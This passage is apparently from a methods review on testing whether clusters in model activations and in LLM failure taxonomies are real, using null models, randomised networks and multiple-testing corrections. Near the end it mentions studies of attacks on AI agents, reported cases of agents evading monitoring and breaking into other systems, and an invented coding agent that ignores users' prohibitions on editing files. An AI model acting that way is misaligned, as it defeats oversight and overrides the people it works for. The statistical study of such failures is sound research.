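Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, instead described each token by its susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how a part of the network would respond if a token became slightly more common after a particular text. To estimate it, they made many small random changes to the trained weights and recorded how the model's error on the token and the effect of each attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) varied together. They did this for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters.

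Their algorithm links every point to its 45 nearest neighbours and searches for sets with low conductance. Conductance is the share of a set's links that lead outside it, with closer links counting for more. The algorithm rejects a candidate set if it finds no clear edge. It found 510 clusters.

Many of these clusters make sense, and the clustering depends on more than spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks used to format text, while different variable names that follow a multiplication sign share a cluster. Gordon and colleagues also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and judged that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

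The same sets of tokens were also tested in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, to check that the clusters were not peculiar to one small model. Their conductance was well below 1 in every model, whereas random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1. This shows that tokens which are close together in the small model tend to stay close in larger ones. It is a better test than checking the clusters against the measurements that formed them.

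But random sets are too easy a comparison here as well. In a row of 780,000 evenly spaced points, each linked to the 22 nearest on either side, a block of 1,000 neighbouring points has about 44,000 link ends, and only 506 of its links lead outside. Its conductance is about 0.01, although the row has no gaps. A random set of 1,000 points would have a conductance of about 0.999. In more dimensions, a block has more surface and so a higher conductance, but its points would still be far better connected to each other than those in a random set.

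A stricter comparison would take sets of neighbours around randomly chosen points in the small model and measure their conductance in the larger ones. Lower conductance for the 510 clusters than for those sets would be evidence that the clusters have edges that persist across models. Gordon and colleagues found only 241 to 358 clusters when they clustered the larger models directly. They suggest this may be because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in large models and because those models respond to more patterns.

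They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on that cluster's tokens but not on tokens from other clusters. About half of the clusters, 259 of 510, had a match. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this rate, since several features can be active on one token while a token belongs to at most one cluster. The rate for random sets of contexts with the same next token would be a useful baseline, because some features respond to particular tokens regardless of context.

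### A t-test on groups of words

Some claims rest on a test that k-means results almost always pass. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes three types of hallucination (a fluent but false statement by a model), based on whether the generated words lie near the centre of the embedding space, in the wrong cluster or far from any cluster. This taxonomy requires word embeddings to have clusters, and Korun looked for them in 11 models.

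Korun divided each model's vocabulary into 40 groups with k-means and calculated each group's cohesion. Cohesion is the average cosine similarity of a group's words to their own centre, minus their average similarity to the other 39 centres. A t-test on the 40 values gave a p-value below 0.001 for every model. Korun concludes that "the clusters are real, not artifacts of k-means".

But cohesion will nearly always be positive, whatever the data look like, because the test uses the same data that formed the groups. A rough calculation for a round Gaussian cloud with 21,712 points in 768 dimensions, the size of the vocabulary data for one of the models, gives a cohesion of about 0.09. Korun's averages were all higher, ranging from 0.11 to 0.28, but real embeddings are neither round nor centred on the origin. Testing whether clusters account for the difference would require simulations with the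 same mean and covariance as the embeddings.

A second result in the paper also fits a cloud without groups. When Korun compared the words in a group with each other instead of with the group's centre, the effect was weaker and often not significant. Korun suggests this is because groups contain opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", which share a subject but are not similar. But the round cloud would show the same pattern, because two points placed in the same group would have an average similarity of only about 0.006, far less than their similarity to the centre.

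Researchers can also use clustering without claiming that groups exist. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding neurons that respond differently to certain languages. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into the two groups whose activations overlap least and treats the smaller group as the candidates. The paper calls this "a selection decision rather than a bimodality assumption". A neuron whose activity varied smoothly across languages would be a poor candidate, but it would not contradict any claim the method relies on.

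### Testing clusters against outside information

Random groups are a suitable null when the test uses information that the clustering did not use. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) asked whether the fixed embeddings a model assigns to words contain any information about meaning. They used k-means to sort the 50,265 tokens of RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, into 200 clusters, then compared the clusters with five sets of ratings from psychology: how pleasant a word is, how concrete it is, how taboo it is, how much its form resembles its meaning, and the age at which people learn it.

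One cluster contains words such as "horrible", "bizarre" and "disgusting". Of its 340 words rated for pleasantness, 79% fall into the lowest three of eight categories, compared with 18% of all rated words. To see how unusual such a result is, Grindrod and Grindrod drew 100,000 random sets of the same size for each cluster and rating. They counted a cluster as sensitive to a rating only if the p-value was below 0.00005, which is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level for 1,000 tests (200 clusters and five ratings).

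| Rating | Sensitive clusters out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of learning | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Resemblance of form and meaning | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

In total, 73 clusters were sensitive to at least one rating. Grindrod and Grindrod discount three of the results because the clusters had very few rated words. They also point out that a cluster may reflect something correlated with a rating, such as the number of syllables, rather than the rating.

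K-means did not use the ratings, so this test avoids the bias in Korun's test. It supports the claim that the embeddings contain information about meaning, which is all that Grindrod and Grindrod claim. It would not support a claim that there are 73 separate kinds of word, because a cluster at the unpleasant end of the embedding space would pass even if pleasantness varied smoothly across that space.

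A large sample can also make every result significant when the test uses outside labels. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning, which rewards good moves. They examined the models' internal representations of all 5,478 positions that can occur in a game. They labelled each position by whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed, its strategic situation and which other positions were its rotations or reflections. They then tested whether positions with different labels lay in different places along the main axis of a two-dimensional map of the representations.

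Every reported test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁸, so Nagar and Tan compared effect sizes instead. In the middle of the best model, the share of variation along the main axis explained by turn fell from 49% to 5% during training, while the share explained by progress through the game rose from 9% to 46%. (These percentages follow from the F-statistics in the paper.) Strategy and symmetry had weak effects throughout.

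Classifiers trained on the full activations could identify both turn and progress perfectly before and after training, so this shift does not mean that the model lost one concept and gained another. Training changed which information was most prominent. As with the moral foundations in OLMo-2, a model can represent something that clustering does not reveal.

A model also does not necessarily use the information that is prominent in its activations. Nagar and Tan replaced a model's activations for one position with those from a position with a different best move. At layer 25 of 28, the model then chose the other position's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 left its moves unchanged. The model evidently did not settle on its move in the middle layers, where the pattern was prominent, and clustering alone could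 not have revealed this.

### Comparing a trained network with randomised ones

Information in the activations may also come from the input and not from anything the network has learned. Two sentences with many words in common will produce similar activations even in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this, based on repeating an analysis on networks with random weights:

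1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a label from the activations.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, keep its architecture, and run the whole analysis again.
3. Repeat this for B randomised networks.
4. Calculate the p-value:

```
      1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high
p  =  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
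                                B + 1
```

The added 1 counts the trained network among the possible outcomes under the null, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper applies the test with 100 randomised networks to three well-known kinds of result. In each case, a simple classifier or regression tries to read some information from the activations at every layer:

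| Information | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT-base | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT-base | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Far better | The final layers are better |

In the experiment with places, much of the apparent knowledge came from the word embeddings. The researchers randomised the network's layers but kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings of place names alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and still accounted for 38% after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so they add something, but much less than they appear to when compared with guessing.

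A study of clusters could use the silhouette as its score, or the share of variance that the groups account for. The study of mathematical reasoning would suit such a test because it runs finished solutions through each model. Researchers could run the same solutions through randomised copies of the models, then repeat the measurements and the search for clusters. If the randomised copies gave equally high silhouettes, the clusters would probably come from the text or the architecture. This comparison would also be fairer than one with random partitions, because k-means would cluster both the real and the comparison data.

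Comparing the trained network with randomised ones would still not show whether the groups are separate. Suppose a randomised network turns the inputs into a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, where the best two-way split removes 0.6% of the variance. Training then stretches the cloud until half of its variance lies along one direction, perhaps from informal to formal writing. The best split now removes 32%. That is more than in any of 100 randomised networks, which gives a p-value of 0.0099, but the trained network's activations would still form a single Gaussian cloud.

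The test can also miss groups that exist. If half of the inputs are computer code and half are poems, they may form two distinct groups in a randomised network as well as in the trained one. The test would then find no significant difference. This would correctly indicate that training did not create the separation, but it would not be evidence against the existence of the groups.

As well as randomising all the weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained version of the network, shuffling labels or rotating the activations at random. Partly trained versions could show when in training a grouping appeared. Rotation is useless for most cluster analyses, because k-means would find the same groups with the same silhouette every time and the p-value would always be 1.

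The paper warns more generally against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, such as concluding that a network computes a concept because a researcher can read the concept from its activations. Concluding that there are gaps between k-means groups because they are tighter than random ones is the same mistake. To claim that training has produced separate groups, a researcher needs to compare the activations with those of randomised networks, to show that the structure is learned, and with a continuous cloud of the same shape, to show that the structure consists of groups.

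## How strong is the evidence for taxonomies of model failures?

Most taxonomies of model failures are built in a similar way. Researchers collect failure cases, have a language model describe what went wrong in each one, and turn the descriptions into embeddings. They then cluster the embeddings and have a language model name the groups. Some systems skip the embeddings and have a language model propose categories directly from the descriptions. *FailureScope* mostly skips the descriptions and clusters tasks by which models fail them.

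Each step can add structure unrelated to why models fail, and a test such as SigClust cannot distinguish this structure from any other. The systems described here also do little to test whether their groups are separate. They rely on predictions, human ratings and agreement with experts. This evidence can show that a taxonomy is useful even if its categories have no clear boundaries between them.

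### Groups that do not come from the failures

Topic is the most obvious source of misleading clusters. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, studied videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks. They had a model explain each failure and, as a baseline for their own method, grouped the explanations with BERTopic, a program that clusters text embeddings. One cluster's keywords included "water", "mug" and "pot", another's included "egg", "bowl" and "pan", and a third's included "bread", "slice" and "toaster". The program seems to have sorted the failures largely by what the robot was handling, even though the explanations were about what went wrong.

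Clusters of model failures can group errors by topic instead of by how the model failed. The ProbeLLM system of Huang and colleagues embeds error descriptions to avoid this problem, but it still produced a cluster for GPT-5.2 about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy.

Tasks can also cluster together because they come from the same benchmark. Twelve of the 18 models in *FailureScope* have no results on three of its six benchmarks, and the method fills each gap with the model's average. Tasks from those three benchmarks therefore share the same twelve values before scaling, which pulls them together regardless of how the models performed. These tasks make up half of the 1,253 that the method clusters. Filling each gap with the task's average instead raises the silhouette score from 0.12 to 0.78 and reduces the number of clusters from 25 to 10.

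A language model that describes thousands of errors will reuse stock phrases, some of which may come from its prompt. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives "Factual Error" as an example in its prompt for proposing categories, and Factual Error is one of the 17 categories in the final taxonomy, though it might well have appeared anyway. In a pipeline that embeds the descriptions, shared wording brings them closer together, so one describing model can produce groups that another would not. Researchers can check for this by having a second model describe the same failures.

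Near-duplicates are a particular problem for ProbeLLM, whose search creates close variants of earlier questions, for example by swapping names. Such variants made up 69% of the questions it generated for GPT-4o-mini from a coding benchmark. Huang and colleagues report cluster sizes for four models, with averages of only 11 to 14 failures per cluster, so one question with a dozen variants could form a cluster by itself.

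Faulty prompts or scoring probably caused many of the failures in *FailureScope*. The paper counts 836 tasks as universal failures, and 809 of them come from the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and MBPP (short Python exercises). At least one of four leading models failed 91% of the MMLU questions and 98% of the MBPP exercises, although leading models normally get most of both right. A scoring fault in both benchmarks would also produce clusters that combine MMLU and MBPP tasks, which the paper presents as evidence of weaknesses that cut across benchmarks.

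The paper identifies another measurement error in its study of attacks on AI agents. For one type of attack, a language-model judge marked 73% to 100% of runs as successful, although the agents sent no network commands. They had only described the malicious script or written it as pseudocode.

### Predicting where another model will fail

Of these systems, *FailureScope* comes closest to testing its clusters against a null without groups. It keeps the cluster labels fixed, shuffles each model's results among the tasks, and recalculates the silhouette score. Over 1,000 shuffles, the score averaged −0.085 and never reached the real data's 0.140.

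This test has the same flaw as the random-partition null, because it never clusters the shuffled data. The paper also lists random assignment among its baselines but gives no result for it.

Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between tasks. If tasks differed only in difficulty, most models would fail the hard ones, and their failures would overlap even without separate kinds of task. A better null would give each task a difficulty and each model an ability, and make the chance of a pass depend on the difference between them. The researcher would simulate results from this null, remove the entries that are missing from the real table, fill the gaps in the same way and rerun the whole clustering.

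The tests on held-out models are more informative. For each model in turn, the researchers rebuilt the taxonomy from the other 17 and predicted on which clusters the held-out model would fail more than half of the tasks. Copying the failure pattern of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. (AUC is the probability that a cluster the model mostly fails gets a higher predicted risk than one it mostly passes, so guessing gives 0.5.)

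This shows that similar models have trouble with similar tasks, so a developer could use the taxonomy to anticipate a new model's weaknesses. But the prediction would also work if the tasks were grouped by dividing a continuous range of difficulty, and perhaps if they were grouped by the six benchmarks. To show that the clusters predict better than these simpler groupings, the researchers would need to report the AUC for those too.

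In another experiment, they used a small sample of tasks to rank a held-out model's weaknesses across the clusters. With 50 tasks, sampling by cluster gave a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for sampling by benchmark and 0.34 for random sampling. With 100 tasks, sampling by benchmark was slightly better than sampling by cluster. However, because the experiment ranks the taxonomy's own clusters, a method that covers each cluster has an advantage whether or not the clusters are real.

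*FailureScope* also reports a silhouette of 0.92 for 363 multi-turn conversation tasks, but this is weaker evidence of clear groups than it sounds. It recorded only a pass or a fail for each of five models, so only 32 patterns are possible. Many tasks have the same pattern and therefore lie at the same point, including many of the 162 tasks in the largest cluster, which every model fails. Silhouettes tend to be high when most of a cluster's members are identical.

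### Clusters of described errors

ProbeLLM tested 12 models with about 500 generated questions each. Huang and colleagues found more clusters in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86) and take this as a sign that cluster counts measure the diversity of a model's failures. But a model that fails more often also produces more points to cluster. Llama 3.1 8B had 19 clusters from about 400 failures and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 10 from about 209, so both had about one cluster for every 21 failures.

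HDBSCAN left 32% to 51% of failures outside any cluster in the five models for which the paper gives figures, so the named failure modes cover only about half to two-thirds of failures.

To check stability, they reran HDBSCAN with different minimum cluster sizes and density settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. Every run used the same failures, so this check did not test whether a new search would find the same groups. In a human evaluation, raters scored 93% on a test of whether the clusters were coherent. But a group of neighbouring points can be coherent even if no gap separates it from other points, as with the solutions to mathematics problems in the previous section.

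None of these checks compares the clusters with what HDBSCAN would find in data without groups. ProbeLLM contrasts failures at a cluster's edge with nearby successes, which helps a language model describe the cluster more narrowly but does not test whether the cluster exists.

### Categories written by a language model

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built their taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, with a language model rather than a clustering algorithm. They sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and had the language model identify the first major error in each answer and give it a short label. The model then processed the labels in batches, proposing categories and revising them as it went. ErrorAtlas has 17 main categories, such as Computation Error, Missing Required Element and Inappropriate Refusal.

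They report that the categories did not overlap, and suggest that this may reflect how well the method consolidates similar errors. But the prompts instructed the model to produce mutually exclusive categories and to choose only one for each error. Some overlap still remained, since a subcategory of Missing Required Element contains "Answer-Choice Mapping Failure" and Answer Selection Error contains "Answer Choice Mapping Error".

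The taxonomy covers 95.2% of the sampled errors. In the accuracy test, a second language model chose between each error's assigned category and another picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the assignments are far from arbitrary. But a random alternative is usually easy to reject, as when the choice is between Unit Conversion Error and Inappropriate Refusal. Logical Reasoning Error and Incomplete Reasoning are much harder to tell apart. A stricter test would always offer the closest competing category.

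They also compared their taxonomy for the MMLU-Pro benchmark with a manual analysis by its creators, and found a similar distribution of GPT-4o's errors. But two analyses can have similar totals and still disagree about individual errors. For example, if two raters each assigned a random half of the errors to a category, their totals would match, but they would disagree on about half of the errors.

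None of this tests whether the errors form distinct groups, and SigClust cannot be applied directly because the language model does not minimise a distance. A researcher could still embed the errors and test two of the categories with SigClust's confirmatory mode. Categories that failed this test could still be useful, since a clinically important division between breast cancer subtypes has failed it.

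Gupta and colleagues also had a language model form the categories, by grouping the explanations under several versions of the same prompt and then merging the results into one taxonomy. Their robot data came with an expert taxonomy of eight failure modes, covering 100 simulated videos and 30 of a real robot, so they could compare each stage with human judgments. Judged by a language model, the automatic explanations matched the experts' in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones, so many explanations were wrong before the grouping began.

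The planned checks were the accuracy of the explanations, the match between the discovered and expert taxonomies, and the assignment of failures to categories. All three use experts as the standard rather than a comparison with data that has no groups. Agreement with experts is good evidence that a taxonomy captures distinctions people care about, particularly if the experts worked independently of the model, but it is not evidence of a gap between the categories. For example, a robot may drop a cup because it both misjudged the cup's position and gripped it badly. Even if such mixed cases are common, experts who share a convention can agree on which category to use.

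### When raters disagree about the category

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gives a detailed account of how a failure taxonomy can go wrong. Twelve models solved mathematics problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records and 1,546 failures. The problems were variations on just eight templates. A fixed model, Claude Sonnet 5, inspected every answer for three kinds of failure:

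- Compositional Collapse: the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
- Reasoning Drift: the early steps are correct, but a later error spreads through the rest of the solution.
- Format Instability: the answer breaks a required format.

A fourth category, Mismodeling, contained the failures with no evidence of the other three. The inspector found evidence of more than one category in 775 failures (50.1%), almost all of which combined Collapse and Drift. To give each failure a single label, the classifier checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in every model.

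When Beesetty checked Drift first instead, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures labelled as Collapse ranged from 26% to 76%. The ranking of failure types therefore depended mostly on the order of the checks. The overlap was larger for models that solved fewer than 10% of the problems (63%), but it was still 39% for the others.

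Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to review 179 answers. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct. For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it, which is the definition of Collapse. They and the inspector agreed on only 72 of the 142, or 50.7%. Given how often each side found Collapse, chance alone would produce agreement on 45.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

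```
kappa = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09
```

Such a low kappa might mean the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers, then reran the inspector model with the human raters' instructions.

| Raters | Answers | Kappa for Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.66 |
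| First native speakers and original inspector | 121 | 0.07 |
| Second native speakers and original inspector | 121 | 0.09 |
| Second native speakers and inspector with human instructions | 106 | 0.64 |

The table leaves out answers that the second speakers or the reinstructed inspector marked as unclear. On the 106 answers in the last row, the original inspector had a kappa of only 0.15 with the second speakers. The people could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the model once it had their instructions. The main problem was the original prompt, which used a slightly broader definition and gave no example. It also asked the model to look for evidence of every failure type in each answer, which may have encouraged it to find some.

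If a different prompt can change which failures a model assigns to a category, it can also change the descriptions a model writes, and with them any clusters built from those descriptions. Comparing two models would not necessarily reveal the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original prompt, agreed with the inspector (kappa 0.35) much more than with either set of human raters (0.09 or less).

The disagreements also led Beesetty to a translation error. In one problem, a family of dogs has "puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions leave out the spots, which changes the correct answer from 89% to 11%. All twelve models scored zero on the affected problems in both languages. The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 reviewed failures as Collapse, while the two sets of native speakers applied that label to only 4 and 8. These failures are nearly identical, so a clustering algorithm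 could easily put them in one tight cluster, and a taxonomy would then include a failure mode caused by a bad translation.

The study covers one taxonomy of school-level mathematics errors. Both sets of human raters saw the same example, which may have increased their agreement, and Beesetty also reviewed one of the languages, Telugu, in the first round. Other taxonomies may do better, and a researcher can check by having people independently rate a sample of cases.

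### Failures that belong to more than one category

SigClust, SHC and k-means all divide items into non-overlapping groups. This suits penguin species, but not a taxonomy in which half of the failures belong to two categories. If a clustering algorithm separated Beesetty's failures perfectly according to the inspector's evidence, the largest group would be the 49% with both Collapse and Drift, a combination the taxonomy has no name for. Failures with Collapse alone would make up 26%, and those with Drift alone 15%.

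Overlap can also lead a researcher to count too many failure modes. Suppose each failure may involve a misread question, an arithmetic slip, both or neither, and that each problem occurs in half of the failures independently of the other. If both problems strongly affect the embeddings, the failures form four clumps at the corners of a square. SHC might correctly accept a first split between failures with and without a misread question, then split each half by arithmetic. All four groups would pass the test, and the researcher might name four failure modes when there are only two causes. With five independent causes, there could be 32 groups.

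The groups in this example are real, but they are combinations of causes. A test that did not reject the null hypothesis would be just as hard to interpret, because if many causes overlap and each has a small effect on the embedding, the data can look like a single Gaussian cloud even though every cause is real and raters can recognise each one.

When categories overlap, researchers do better to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each one. They can then measure whether raters agree on the answer, how often two categories occur together, and whether each category predicts anything about new cases. Gupta and colleagues partly do this by letting a language model assign a failure to more than one cluster.

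### Comparing failures with successes

Even perfect clusters of failures would not show that a model has distinct ways of failing, because its successes may form the same clusters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five school subjects, and fails 20% in every subject. The 200 failures will probably form five clusters, and the 800 correct answers would form the same five. SigClust will reject the hypothesis that the failures come from a single Gaussian distribution. A language model labeling the clusters might name one "errors in historical reasoning", although the model being tested is no worse at history than at the other subjects.

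Two comparisons would show whether the clusters are related to failure. In the first, the researcher pools failures and successes, clusters them without giving the algorithm the outcomes, and compares the groups' failure rates. If one group of 200 questions had 70 failures and the other 800 questions had 130, the rates would be 35% and 16%, a difference of about five standard errors. An ordinary significance test is valid here because the outcomes played no part in forming the groups, but the researcher still needs to correct for the number of groups and allow for dependence between items.

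The descriptions must also be written without information about whether the answer is correct. ProbeLLM's error descriptions come from comparing a model's answer with the correct one, so the model's correct answers have no equivalent descriptions. The describing model could instead summarise how each answer approaches the problem.

The second comparison tests whether failures are more tightly clustered than successes. The researcher draws many random sets of successes, each matched to the failures in size and mix of subjects, and clusters every set the same way as the failures. If the failures are no more tightly grouped, their clusters probably come from the questions. Unlike a Gaussian cloud, this null includes the effects of topics, templates and the habits of the model that wrote the descriptions.

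Both comparisons need an ordinary sample of questions. ProbeLLM's search does not provide one, so a researcher would have to collect new questions that fit a cluster's description and measure how often the model fails them.

A higher failure rate in a group would show that the group matters, but not that it has a clear boundary, because a smooth gradient in difficulty could also produce a higher rate. It also would not identify the cause, since the group may differ from other questions in several ways.

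Researchers can get evidence about causes by changing the questions. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) defines a failure mode as a minimal condition whose presence makes a wrong answer more likely. The method proposes candidate conditions from a model's failed solutions, adds them to problems the model solved, and removes them from problems it failed. If a problem's correct answer changes, the method recalculates the answer.

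Conditions may interact, so Yang measures the effect of each with its Shapley value. This is the average change in accuracy from adding the condition, over every order in which the conditions could be added. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with neither condition A nor condition B, 60% with only A, 80% with only B, and 30% with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 30 points if A is added first and by 50 points if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −40 points. Adding B lowers accuracy by 10 or 30 points, so its value is −20 points. The two values sum to −60 points, the total change in accuracy from adding both conditions.

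This approach can be used even if the failure modes overlap or do not form clusters, but researchers must be able to add or remove the conditions it tests without changing much else. That is easier when the condition is a distracting sentence in a mathematics problem than when it is something that leads an agent to misbehave during a long task.

### Very small collections

The most serious failures are often too few to cluster. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. A reader might want to sort these cases into types, such as evading monitoring and breaking into other systems.

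A dendrogram of 19 cases has 18 splits, but SHC could test very few of them. With a minimum of ten cases per node, as in the simulations described earlier, it could test the first split at the full 0.05 level. If that split divided the cases into ten and nine, only the group of ten would be large enough to test again, with a cutoff of 0.025. SHC could then support at most three groups, however many types of misbehaviour there were.

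The tests would also have little power. A rough calculation for 19 cases drawn from two equally common groups that differ along a single direction gives SigClust about a 40% chance of detecting the groups if their centres are three standard deviations apart. The chance falls to about 14% if they are two apart. Embeddings with a thousand dimensions could make detection even harder. The tests would therefore probably not rule out a single Gaussian cloud, even if the cases fell into two fairly distinct types.

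A collection of failures can include many runs but give few items to cluster. In its study of attacks on agents, *FailureScope* includes 630 runs but clusters only nine items, one for each combination of three attacks and three models. It uses three groups because that number gave the highest silhouette score, 0.71. With a minimum of ten items, SHC would not test the first split.

The 19 cases are also not a random sample of misbehaviour, because someone had to notice each incident and OpenAI had to decide to publish it. Some may involve the same model or the same type of task, which would leave fewer than 19 independent observations. Even if they were independent and representative, a type of failure that makes up 15% of all misbehaviour would have nearly a 5% chance of not appearing among them.

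With only 19 cases, it is better to read all of them than to cluster them. Several people can independently label each case with every feature that applies, check how far they agree, and then compare the cases with ordinary runs. Suppose 12 of the 19 agents had met a blocked permission shortly before misbehaving. The 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 38% to 84%. Even with so few cases, this would be a strong lead if only 5% of comparable runs without misbehaviour included a blocked permission, but it would mean very little if 60% did.

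## How would a taxonomy be tested from start to finish?

Suppose a developer has 500 reports of failures by a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands. This example and its results are invented. Each report comes from a different user and a different task, so the reports are independent. A language model describes what went wrong in each report, each of three embedding models turns the descriptions into vectors, and Ward's linkage builds a dendrogram from each set of vectors.

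The developer prefers the tree from the first embedding model. This tree divides the reports into branches of 300 and 200, then divides the 200 into 140 and 60. In the branch of 200, the agent broke an instruction the user had given earlier in the task. In the 60, that instruction was a prohibition, such as not to edit a certain file. The developer wants to publish the groups of 300, 140 and 60 as three kinds of failure.

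### Deciding what counts as a test

The family of tests has to include every analysis that could have supplied the published result. If the developer would have published whichever of the three trees looked best, the study had three chances of producing a false taxonomy, even if only one tree appears in the paper. The same applies to layers, distance measures, numbers of groups and random seeds. A study of activations that tries 12 layers, two distances and five seeds has 120 trees to choose from, and dividing 0.05 equally among them gives the test at the root of each tree a threshold of 0.00042.

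*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem on a language model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested whether each main direction of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Without a correction for the number of tests, some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, although the model had learned nothing.

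Trying many methods also inflates scores that involve no p-value. In *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, Ullmann, Peschel and colleagues (2023) clustered people by their gut bacteria using 31 combinations of methods. They kept the combination with the highest silhouette score and applied it to a second random sample of the same size. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the score fell by 20% with 100 people in each sample, 18% with 250 and 11% with 500. The drop tended to be smaller when they tried only five combinations. They point out that the same bias arises if 31 teams each try one combination and only the team with the best result publishes.

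The simplest correction in the example is Bonferroni, which divides the 0.05 equally among the three trees, so the cutoff at each root is 0.0167.

The developer does not always have to divide the 0.05 among the trees. If the developer picks the embedding model before seeing any clusters, or picks it using other reports, there is only one tree to test. If the developer commits to publishing only groups that pass in all three trees, each tree can use the full 0.05, because a group that is false in one tree would still have to pass the test in that tree to be published.

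A third option is to repeat the choice inside the simulation. For example, a researcher who tries the three weightings of the cluster index that Keefe and Marron suggest can calculate all three z-scores for the real data and for every simulated data set, keep the strongest from each, and compare the real one with the simulated ones. The p-value then accounts for the choice. This also works for choosing the number of groups. Restarting k-means from 20 seeds and keeping the tightest result adds no tests if the simulated data get the same 20 restarts, but choosing the seed whose groups are easiest to name adds tests.

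### How many simulations each cutoff needs

Within each tree, the cutoffs shrink in proportion to the number of items, as in SHC. The branch of 200 has a cutoff of 0.0167 × 199/499, or 0.0066, and the branch of 60 has a cutoff of 0.0167 × 59/499, or 0.0020. Each branch is tested against its cutoff for whether it contains two groups, so the group of 60 counts as a separate group if the branch of 200 passes, whether or not the 60 can be divided further.

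| Reports under the node | Cutoff | Fewest simulations that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0167 | 60 |
| 300 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 140 | 0.0046 | 215 |
| 60 | 0.0020 | 507 |

The last column follows from the smallest p-value that a simulation can produce. If b of m simulated data sets are at least as tightly grouped as the real data, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), as in the test with randomised networks. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this formula is exact, because under the null hypothesis the real data set is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 data sets. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is below the cutoff for the 60 reports only if m is at least 507.

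Many programs report b/m instead, which can be zero. In an illustration by Kimes and colleagues, a node with 96 items has an empirical p-value of 0 after 1,000 simulations, where the exact formula gives 0.001. This difference can break the error control. With 100 simulations, a group with no real division has a 1 in 101 chance of getting a p-value of zero, which is five times the error rate permitted at the node with 60 reports. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random rearrangements each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

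In practice, 507 simulations are too few, because the split fails if even one simulated index is below the observed one. A split with a true p-value of 0.001 would fail 40% of the time. With 9,999 simulations, a split passes if no more than 18 simulated indices are lower, so one with the same true p-value would fail less than 1% of the time.

Fitting a normal curve to a small number of simulations requires less computation but adds two errors. First, the width of the curve is uncertain. A hundred simulations determine the standard deviation only to within about 7%, so a p-value of 0.0020 could easily be 0.001 or 0.0036 with an exact standard deviation. Second, the normal curve's tail may have the wrong shape. If the simulated indices follow a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which is hard to distinguish from a normal curve using 100 values, a fitted p-value of 0.0020 corresponds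 to a true one of about 0.0046, and a split of the 60 reports would pass when it should fail.

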